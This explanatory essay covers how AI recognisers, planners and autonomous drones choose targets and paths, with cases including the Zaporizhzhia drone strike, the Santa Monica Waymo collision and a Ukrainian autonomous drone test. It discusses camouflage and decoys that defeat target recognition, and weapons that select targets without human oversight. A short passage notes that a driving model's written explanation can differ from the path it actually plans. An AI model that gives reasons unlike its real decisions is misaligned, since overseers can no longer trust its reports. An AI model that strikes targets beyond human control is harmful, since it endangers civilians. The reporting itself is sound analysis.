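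Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a network trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. That is hard to guarantee because the two share nearly all their visual features. An army may also hire an ordinary bus to move troops, or use a military one to evacuate civilians.

Identifying a target sometimes depends on information that a camera can't capture. In March 2026, an apparently American strike hit an elementary school in Iran and killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls, according to the legal site Lawfare. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a case from the 2003 Iraq war, in which an American Patriot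 missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew followed the system's recommendation to fire, killing both men aboard the jet. One of several causes was that the jet was not broadcasting the signal that would have identified it.

People also misjudge what they see. Lawfare mentions an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a mistaken identification. Some experts therefore argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a drone that examines its target, even imperfectly, is safer than an artillery shell that cannot. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is a shell and the software can refuse to strike, but weaker when the alternative is an operator who can watch the video for several minutes and ask someone else what the building is.

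### Decoys, paint and retraining

Software can fail to recognise a target in a disguise that a person would see through. In 2023, pictures of Russian military aircraft with car tyres on their wings puzzled observers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the plane. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, and both Russia and Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery.

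In 2026 Russian lorries appeared with bold black and white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the network was trained on. A person can still recognise a striped lorry, but the network, he said, would need retraining on thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Soon afterwards a lorry appeared with swirls instead of stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, said that his side was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage, but declined to give details.

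Repainting a lorry takes less work than updating the drones to recognise it. A crew can repaint one in a day, while the developers have to notice the new pattern, collect or simulate enough examples of it, retrain the network and install the new version on drones across the front. They also have to check that the retrained network has not started to flag striped civilian lorries.

Nobody has published detection rates from before and after the stripes appeared, so the argument that they work is based on how such networks learn. Stripes also make a lorry conspicuous to a human operator. Ukraine says that a person authorises every strike, so stripes that hide a lorry from the software may still help the pilot find it.

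CSIS reports that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to recognition. Both can be true if the software does well against disguises it has trained on and badly against new ones. People who design disguises can't be sure they will work either. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) studied ways of altering images so that a network fails to detect vehicles, and they point out that these alterations can stop working when the vehicle's type, angle, position or apparent size changes. For example, a pattern that works from the side at 2 kilometres may fail from above at 200 metres.

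In a war, the enemy effectively chooses the pictures a drone has to recognise, whereas the developers choose them in an ordinary test. The enemy has every reason to pick the ones on which the recogniser does worst. A network's score on last month's footage is therefore likely to overstate how well it performs now, much as KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness to the ring attack. The network has to be retrained for as long as the enemy keeps changing its appearance.

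Civilians are also trying to confuse drones' image recognition. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that plastic sheets now stand at odd angles around propane tanks in the city of Zaporizhzhia for this purpose, in response to a strike in July 2026.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July about six small fixed-wing Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. None was transmitting radio signals. According to the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed one of them to fly to the station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact object to attack, most likely the propane tanks it had learned to recognise.

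The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach to the target, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The immediate failure was in the drone's flying, not its target recognition. No public evidence shows whether the software had already locked onto a tank when the drone hit the building, or whether it detected the people below, so the strike is poor evidence of how well the recognition software worked. It does show that a system can kill the wrong people even if it labels its target correctly.

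Ukrainian investigators based their account on several findings of varying strength. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This makes remote piloting by radio very unlikely, but a drone that flies to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The wreckage contained a small consumer computer made by Nvidia. Such a computer can run a recogniser, but it can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and investigators found terrain images for that purpose. The best evidence is the code, which Ukrainian specialists could examine because the computer was not encrypted. They said it showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack.

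Outsiders have not been able to check all of this. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news site, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the photographs. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that Russia has not acknowledged the incident. Still, Ukraine had recovered similar drones before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing them in the city since May, which makes a misreading of one wreck less likely.

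Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right about the training, its recogniser had to handle the differences between simulation and reality as well as the conditions of a real city.

### Target or aim point

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. Hindustan Times gives a similar account, in which people picked only the area and the software searched it for a type of object it had learned to attack. It cites the ICRC's explanation that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

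On the other reading, which Amy McAuliffe gives in Salon, people selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point. She still calls this autonomous targeting, but a less comprehensive form. Someone who aims a missile at a warship has chosen the target, even if the missile's seeker determines which part of the hull it hits. On this reading, the propane tank is like that part of the hull.

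Both readings rest on the same facts but differ over whether the target was the station or the tank. Knowing whether the drone would have attacked a similar tank in the yard next door would largely settle the question. If the software restricted the drone to the station, people chose the target in any ordinary sense, but if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it found nearby, the machine chose it. The published accounts don't give the limits of its search, so the evidence doesn't yet support calling the strike "fully autonomous", as many headlines did, although the strike may well meet the ICRC's definition.

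On either interpretation, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say the trials targeted pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. Even if the recogniser had labelled every propane tank correctly, that would not have made the station a lawful target.

### The V2U

As described, Russia's V2U drone is a clearer case of machine selection than the one at Zaporizhzhia, where operators had named a single site. McAuliffe says the V2U's systems are set up to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. Tom's Hardware dates the drone's first combat use to February 2025 and reports that Russia spent months testing self-targeting on it before starting AI-guided flights of the cheaper, mass-produced Molniya.

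A drone that only follows a target chosen by its operator can carry the same camera and computer as one that chooses for itself, because the difference lies in the software. Ukrainian investigators have found the same model of Nvidia computer in the V2U, the Molniya, a version of the Shahed attack drone and a cruise missile, so the computer alone doesn't establish what a drone can do. That is why the unencrypted code from Zaporizhzhia was so useful, and why the missing communications equipment on later V2Us is only indirect evidence of their abilities.

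The Russian drones that a Ukrainian radio expert described in May 2025 may have been V2Us. According to the Institute for the Study of War, they reportedly navigated by comparing the terrain with stored images. Their wings had different colours so that they could recognise one another, which was easy because the designers could choose the colours. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in several parts of the front. At that rate it would have launched at least 900 in a month, enough to learn a good deal about how often the drones recognised targets correctly. Russia has not published those results, and Ukraine's accounts of the wreckage describe what the drones carried, not how often they chose correctly.

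## How a driverless car predicts others and chooses a manoeuvre

A driverless car that has recognised a cyclist still has to predict where she will be in three seconds. If a parked van blocks her lane, she may swing out round it, stop behind it or turn off before reaching it. The car has to choose a speed and a path before it is clear which she will do.

### Several futures at once

Prediction software produces several possible paths and gives each a probability. For the cyclist, these might be 70% for swinging out, 25% for stopping and 5% for turning off. Using only the most likely path would leave out the 30% chance that the cyclist does something else. Averaging the paths could be worse still, because a path halfway between swinging out to the left and turning off to the right would run into the back of the van.

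*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Waymo models that predict how road users will move. A model receives the last five seconds of movement around the car, along with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. It then generates the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, which can include the driverless car. It chooses one small movement at a time from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses one word at a time. The choices are partly random, so each run can give a different future. If a cyclist swings out in 70 of 100 runs, the estimated probability that she will swing out is 70%.

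The model predicts all eight together because road users respond to one another. Suppose two cars approach a gap that only one can fit through, and each is equally likely to go first. Separate predictions would give a 25% chance that both enter the gap and a 25% chance that both wait. In practice, one driver usually hesitates and the other goes. A joint prediction can capture this because it bases each car's next movement on what both have done so far.

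The driverless car's own moves also change what other drivers do. If its planner treats the other cars' paths as fixed when joining a dense lane of traffic, it may never find a gap, although a human driver would edge over until somebody made room. But if the planner assumes that people always make room, it will eventually push in front of a distracted driver. It therefore needs a separate forecast of what the other drivers will do for each move it considers. For example, the driver behind might make room 80% of the time if the car signals and edges over, but only 20% of the time if it holds back.

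Recordings of human driving are an imperfect source for those numbers. People often pull in because they have already noticed the other driver slowing down or waving them in. A network trained on the recordings learns that drivers usually make room for a car that pulls in, and it may wrongly predict that pulling in will cause a driver to make room.

Predictions can also be too cautious. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) built a model of a human driver that generates many physically possible paths for another car. Without further information, the model would react to every car in the next lane as if it might swerve. Schumann and colleagues therefore assigned a lower probability to paths that break traffic rules, until the other car starts to break one. The model also assumes that the other car does not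 react to the driver, which is reasonable in the last second before a crash but would not work for merging.

### How the weights decide

A planner typically generates many candidate paths and gives each a cost, such as

cost = w₁ · risk + w₂ · rule-breaking + w₃ · delay + w₄ · discomfort

The risk estimate comes from the predictions, and either the designers or a training process sets the weights. Suppose a delivery van blocks the car's lane, and the car can only get round it by crossing a solid centre line. The scores below are invented.

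| Path | Risk | Rule-breaking | Delay (seconds) | Discomfort | Cost with w₃ = 1 | Cost with w₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Pass slowly | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 64 |
| Pass quickly | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 90 | 92 |

The other weights are 10 for risk, 20 for rule-breaking and 2 for discomfort. The car waits if each second of delay has a weight of 1, but passes slowly if that weight is 2, even though the scene and the predictions are the same. Even with a weight of 1, the car would pass if the predicted wait were longer than 48 seconds, because enough delay outweighs any fixed penalty. Engineers can prevent this by adding rules that no time saving can override.

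### A rule for following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a well-known set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape a driver who swerves into it.

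For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car might brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

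Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. In the worst case, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres before it brakes. By then it is doing 16 metres a second and needs another 32 metres to stop. The front car travels about 14.1 metres while stopping, which reduces the gap needed by the same amount. The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres.

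More than half of this 26-metre gap comes from assuming that the front car may brake twice as hard as the one behind. If the rear car could also rely on braking at 8 m/s², it would need less than 10 metres. Other drivers tend to cut into a 26-metre gap, but 10 metres is enough only with good tyres and a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not want cars to drive so defensively that they block traffic, and left the values to be settled with regulators.

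*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars obeying the following-distance rule do not collide within the mathematical model. But the model takes the cars' positions and speeds as given. If the software measures the front car's speed as 15 metres a second when it is actually 12, the true safe distance is about 31 metres, so a car that keeps 26 metres away is 5 metres too close. If the software does not detect the front car at all, it cannot calculate a safe distance from it. In the Tempe crash, a following-distance rule could not have helped while Uber's software placed Elaine Herzberg outside the car's path.

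Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately by having at least two independent systems detect every object. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, cites later extensions, including one for uncertain perception.

### Learning by copying people

RSS limits what a car may do but doesn't specify how to drive well within those limits. Many newer planners learn this from people. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what a human driver did next in a recorded situation. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers and left out every mile the software had driven.

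Copying human drivers works best in situations those drivers have been in. If the network steers slightly too far right, and the car ends up 30 centimetres from its usual position in the lane, the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, because skilled drivers rarely go there. The network's next choice is likely to be a little worse, which may take the car further away still.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, of Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how bad this could get. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at the start spoils all T steps and one halfway through spoils half of them. Adding up these possibilities gives a bound of

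ε · T²

extra bad steps. With ten decisions a second and one mistake in 10,000, the bound is 1 for a ten-second drive, 4 for twenty seconds and 36 for a minute. If the car recovered from every mistake at once, the expected numbers would be only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. Real cars usually fall between the two, because many small errors in steering correct themselves.

A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, the engineers add these examples to the training data, and the process repeats. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If an expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u extra bad steps, the bound is roughly u · ε · T, which grows in proportion to time rather than to time squared. In a kart-racing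 game, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, while ordinary copying did not improve with more data.

A car company can't let a half-trained network make its mistakes in traffic. In 2018 Waymo researchers found that copying 30 million examples of good driving was not enough for complex situations, so they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course or was about to crash. A network can instead make its mistakes in simulation. Rowe and colleagues trained their student policy with a method much like DAgger, using the teacher policy as the expert.

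### Tests on recorded drives

The simplest test of a planner replays a recorded drive and measures how far the planned path is from the one the human took. Engineers call this an open-loop test because the planner's choices have no effect on the recording. If the planner steers 10 centimetres too far right, the next frame still shows the car where the human driver put it, so the test can't detect errors that build up.

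A useless planner can also score well. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames a second. A planner that always repeats the last action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, and wrong only when the light changes. In a closed-loop test, where the system's own actions change what it meets next, the same planner never leaves the junction. In 2024, researchers found a real case on a popular open-loop benchmark, where networks that relied mainly on the car's own recent motion did about as well as ones that analysed the camera images.

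Distance from the human's path is also a poor measure of quality. Leaving half a metre more room than the human did when passing a parked van may be harmless, but stopping half a metre later may put the car on a crossing. In 2025 Waymo released about 4,000 recordings of rare situations in which people had rated several possible paths, so a planner can get credit for a good choice the driver did not make. The ratings fix the scoring, but the road users in the recordings still do not react to the planner.

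Baniodeh and colleagues checked whether open-loop and closed-loop tests agree. Within their family of models, networks with lower training errors also did better in closed-loop simulation. This is good evidence that more training improved these planners' driving in simulation. It doesn't show that an open-loop score can rank planners with different designs, since all the planners tested were of the same kind.

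Closed-loop tests are reliable only if the simulated drivers react as real ones would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that is accurate for one planner may be inaccurate for another. If the new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses real drivers, but the simulated drivers are never confused, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes. They conclude that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the planner. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary braking, because engineers can compare simulated braking with recordings.

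### Separate programs, one network or written reasons

In a modular car, separate programs recognise objects, predict their movement and plan a path. Engineers can inspect what each program passes to the next, which is how the NTSB was able to reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second. But the planner cannot use details that the earlier programs leave out. If it receives only a child's position and speed, for example, it cannot take into account that she is looking back at a friend.

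An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a path, and training adjusts all of it at once, so the network can learn which details matter. Tesla switched its driver-assistance software to this approach in 2024. But engineers find it harder to trace a mistake in such a network, and it has to learn from realistic images, which take far more computing power to simulate than boxes on a map. Rowe and colleagues' camera-based policy did not finish all its routes, which suggests that the approach still needs much improvement when it learns mainly from simulation.

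Waymo combines the two. It trains its networks together but keeps an explicit description of objects and roads between them.

The Waymo scaling study tested a planner that receives recognised objects rather than camera images. Its training error followed a power law, which means each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by about the same proportion. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten times the computing power is best spent on a model about four times as large, trained on a little under three times as many examples. For the same amount of training, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, which helps because it has to run in a car. The researchers suspect that driving models need relatively more data because unusual manoeuvres are rare in driving data. The results are averages, so they do not show how quickly the planner improves in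 the rarest situations.

Small models can partly make up for their size by generating more possible futures and grouping them. Beyond a certain point, a larger model that generates fewer futures uses the car's computing power more efficiently.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes out its reasoning before planning a path. Nvidia reports that in closed-loop simulation it had at least a quarter fewer close encounters than a version that planned without explanations. This is better evidence than the accuracy of its planned paths, but both results come from Nvidia's own tests.

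The explanation may not be the real reason for the path. A model can generate the text "slow down for the cyclist" and then plan a path on which the car doesn't slow down. Nvidia added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between the explanation and the path, and its measure of consistency rose by 37%. Engineers can use such explanations to find mistakes faster, but they still need to check the path itself.

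### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) relies on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, went round the front of it and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, which had hidden her.

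The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB has not published a probable cause or an impact speed.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's crash report to the regulator, gives the speed as 6 mph. Waymo says its "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the difference matters a great deal, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one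 at 6 mph.

If the car and the modelled human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. By this rough arithmetic, the car would need to start braking about a quarter of a second earlier to gain the extra 2 metres. A computer could quite plausibly react that much faster than a person.

But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models of this kind leave out whether the driver should have slowed down before the child became visible. He argues that a child coming out from between stopped vehicles at drop-off time is a normal event and that a careful driver would expect it. He told Axios' *Robot vs.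 human* (2026) that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records.

The same arithmetic supports his point. If the Waymo car started braking 0.2 seconds after the girl appeared, it would have stopped just short of her from about 16 mph. The human driver, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped short from about 12 mph. So a person who had slowed to 12 mph on seeing the queue would have done better than a quick-reacting car at 17 mph. These figures are sensitive to the assumed braking and the claimed impact speed, but small differences in starting speed clearly mattered.

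No practical speed lets a car stop in time for every hidden person who might step out. To stop for a child who steps out one metre ahead, even a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds would have to drive at about 6 mph, and people would not accept that speed past every parked van. A planner has to weigh the delay against the chance that someone is there, which is much higher outside a school at 8:30 a.m. than at midnight. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres adds about five seconds, a delay worth accepting beside a queue of parents dropping off children.

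The car had plenty of evidence that this was such a place. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, although the NTSB describes the vehicles as a queue. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution. It may have been driving cautiously, since 17 mph was well below the limit, or it may have been speeding up after the turn. Waymo's account does not make clear which.

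Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above 15 mph inside the school zone moments earlier. The published figures don't establish this, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could accelerate gently to 17 mph within about seven metres, before it needed to brake for the girl.

Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, defends the car by comparing it with ordinary drivers, many of whom speed in school zones. A faster car would have hurt the girl much more. He and Koopman can both be right, because the car may have driven better than a typical parent in a hurry but worse than a careful one. Missy Cummings told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was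 doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since described part of what she was doing.

Waymo now has a model that could address Koopman's objection. Its older model of an attentive human covers when a person reacts to a threat, while the new one, ReD, can also represent a driver who slows down in advance (Waymo, 2026). ReD is based on the work of Schumann and colleagues, who compared their model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing the centre line and a car failing to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian, so the model would need further testing before anyone could rely on its results for the Santa Monica collision. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published in November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reports no outcome.

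## How a drone's decision to strike is made

A driverless car's planner mostly chooses a path and a speed, while a drone strike involves broader choices about where to search, which class of object counts as a target, which individual object to attack, when to attack it, and whether to break off.

### Who makes each choice

| Choice | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
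| Where to search | Pilot, during the flight | Pilot, until lock-on | Commander, before launch |
| Which class of object counts | Commander and pilot | Commander and pilot | Commander and developers, before launch |
| Which individual object | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| When to strike | Pilot | Pilot, to within a few seconds | Software |
| Whether to break off | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works; then software, if it has a rule for this | Software, if it has a rule for this; a supervisor, if there is a link |

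People launch an autonomous weapon, set its search area and give it a target profile. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a profile that describes a type of military vehicle by its shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction. The weapon then matches a particular vehicle to the profile without a person having done so first.

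Real strikes don't always fit one column. For the Zaporizhzhia strike, the answer in the third row depends on whether the "object" was the petrol station or the propane tank.

### Limits set before launch

Someone who cannot choose a drone's individual target can still limit what the software can choose, by restricting the class of target and when, where and for how long the drone is used. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for controls on weapons, proposes in *Target profiles* (2020) that users should have a legal duty to control the time, duration and location of any use.

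A rough calculation shows why area and time matter. Suppose civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at an average rate of r an hour, independently of one another. The chance that at least one enters an area of A square kilometres during T hours is

1 − e^(−r·A·T)

If r is 0.1 and a drone searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, there is a 1.7% chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area during the search. If it searches ten square kilometres for an hour, the chance is 63%. Whether the drone then attacks the vehicle depends on its recogniser.

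Existing weapons differ widely in these limits. The ICRC (2016) describes loitering munitions, which search a wide area for a long time, and torpedoes that wait underwater for long periods before attacking by themselves. It also counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons. A mine stays in one place, but its target may be anything that presses on it, and it can remain active for years after the war ends.

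Most autonomous weapons in use today have much tighter limits. According to the ICRC, armies typically use them against missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. So their record is poor evidence of how safely a drone could hunt for lorries on a public road.

Each limit also depends on equipment that may fail. A drone that must stay inside a set area needs an accurate position fix, and the enemy may be jamming or faking satellite signals. A limit on target class is only as reliable as the software that identifies targets. A time limit is easier to enforce, since a small drone's battery runs out anyway.

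Even when the equipment works, the commander has to forecast who will be in the area. The calculation above assumes light, steady traffic, but civilians often leave a town together when the fighting shifts. A lorry that carried troops may carry their families an hour later, and friendly troops may advance into the area sooner than expected. A shorter search leaves less time for such changes but does not rule them out, since a soldier can surrender within seconds.

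### What the law requires of an attack

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, and the United States, which is not, accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature. A hotel may qualify while troops are sleeping in it and stop qualifying when they leave.

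Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians may be harmed. The protocol prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the test concerns what the attacker could expect, the number of civilians actually killed does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

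As precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

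Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous weapon's attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can judge the attack. The commander would have to be satisfied before activating the weapon that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That would be hard if the weapon searched an empty field for ten minutes, and close to impossible if it searched a town for a day.

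### What a rule can decide

Some of this can be written as software. A rule such as "Attack only objects that score at least 0.95 as a tank" works fairly well for distinction because a tank is nearly always a military objective. But the score has to be reliable, and the Air Force program gave high scores to wrong identifications when the viewing angle was new. The protocol requires that a person be treated as a civilian in cases of doubt, but it gives no number for how much doubt is enough.

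The rule fails for a lorry even with perfect recognition, because the same lorry is a lawful target on one trip and not on the next. The difficulty is greater with people, because whether they may be attacked can depend on their motives, even when a camera would record the same movements. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants to sell them for himself, but he may be attacked during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy.

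Surrender has no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. Programmers could make a drone hold fire when it detects a white flag, whichever meaning is intended, but they could not list every gesture a wounded or frightened person might make.

The proportionality test resembles the car planner's cost formula, with a weight that sets how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Civilian harm can be estimated roughly. If there is a 20% chance that two civilians are near the target, and each would have a 50% chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is 0.2 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. Armed forces already make such estimates before planned strikes, although indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power, is much harder to include.

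Military advantage has no standard unit of measurement. Destroying a bridge may decide a battle if an enemy column is an hour away from it, but may achieve little if the column crossed an hour ago. A fixed rule, such as a maximum of 0.2 expected deaths per bridge, would set the same limit for both attacks. A commander could instead judge how much destroying the bridge would matter at that point in the battle and set a limit for that attack alone. The drone would then be applying a human judgement, but that judgement goes out of date as the battle changes.

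Some precautions are easy to write as abort conditions, such as breaking off if a bus comes within 50 metres or crashing into open ground if the drone has found no target after ten minutes. Deciding which precautions are "feasible" is harder, since they may include waiting an hour, sending a second drone to look or using a smaller warhead.

Rules that stop a strike are generally easier to write than rules that justify one. A list of hospitals that a drone may never approach can be too long without harming civilians, though it may let some military targets escape. A list of reasons to attack is dangerous if it leaves out even one exception.

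### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

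Ten quadcopters took part around the middle of 2024, near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* says they were to fly 3 to 5 kilometres to the front in about ten minutes on a preprogrammed route. There they switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched a set area and attacked what they found. Some reports call the drones preprogrammed, perhaps because people set the route, but the software still had to find the targets.

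The drones sent back no video and had no link to an operator. The aviation journalist Russ Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that remotely piloted drones the team later sent to the area found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Nobody watched the attack, and the claim that the drones killed the two men is inferred from what lay on the ground afterwards. The inference is reasonable if the truck was intact shortly before, but the reports mention no earlier picture, and artillery or other drones could have hit the same place. The remains also cannot show how the software chose its target, because a drone that dived at anything warm would leave much the same wreckage as one that recognised soldiers. It is not known what, if anything, the rest of the ten drones hit.

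Kokhanovskyy is the only witness the reports name. He has an interest in showing that the technology works, because he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He is less likely to have made the story up entirely, though, because he was describing something his government says it does not allow, at an event hosted by its own embassy. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. It is also unclear who made the drones. Niles calls them Kokhanovskyy's own, but RBC-Ukraine says his present company, Aero Center, was not involved.

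Accounts of the target class differ too. RBC-Ukraine says the drones were to attack any enemy objects. Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is literally true, the drones had no limit on target class, and the team relied entirely on the area and the short flight to protect anyone who should not be attacked. The team may have had good reason to think that no civilians were there, but it could hardly have known that there would be no wounded soldiers on an active front line.

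Kokhanovskyy says the test was a one-off. An academic who spoke to New Scientist took this as a sign that drones work better with people in control, but the legal ban and the risk of hitting Ukrainian troops would also explain why there was only one test. The test probably happened much as Kokhanovskyy describes, but it provides almost no evidence about how well such drones tell one target from another.

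### Fear and anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasons that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, and that it doesn't act out of revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those who reported high levels of anger were more likely to have done so.

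Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that blocks any attack that breaks a stored set of rules, much as Waymo's checker blocks unsafe paths. He claims only that such a machine might do better than people, not that it would be perfect, and he has supported a moratorium on these weapons until someone shows that it does.

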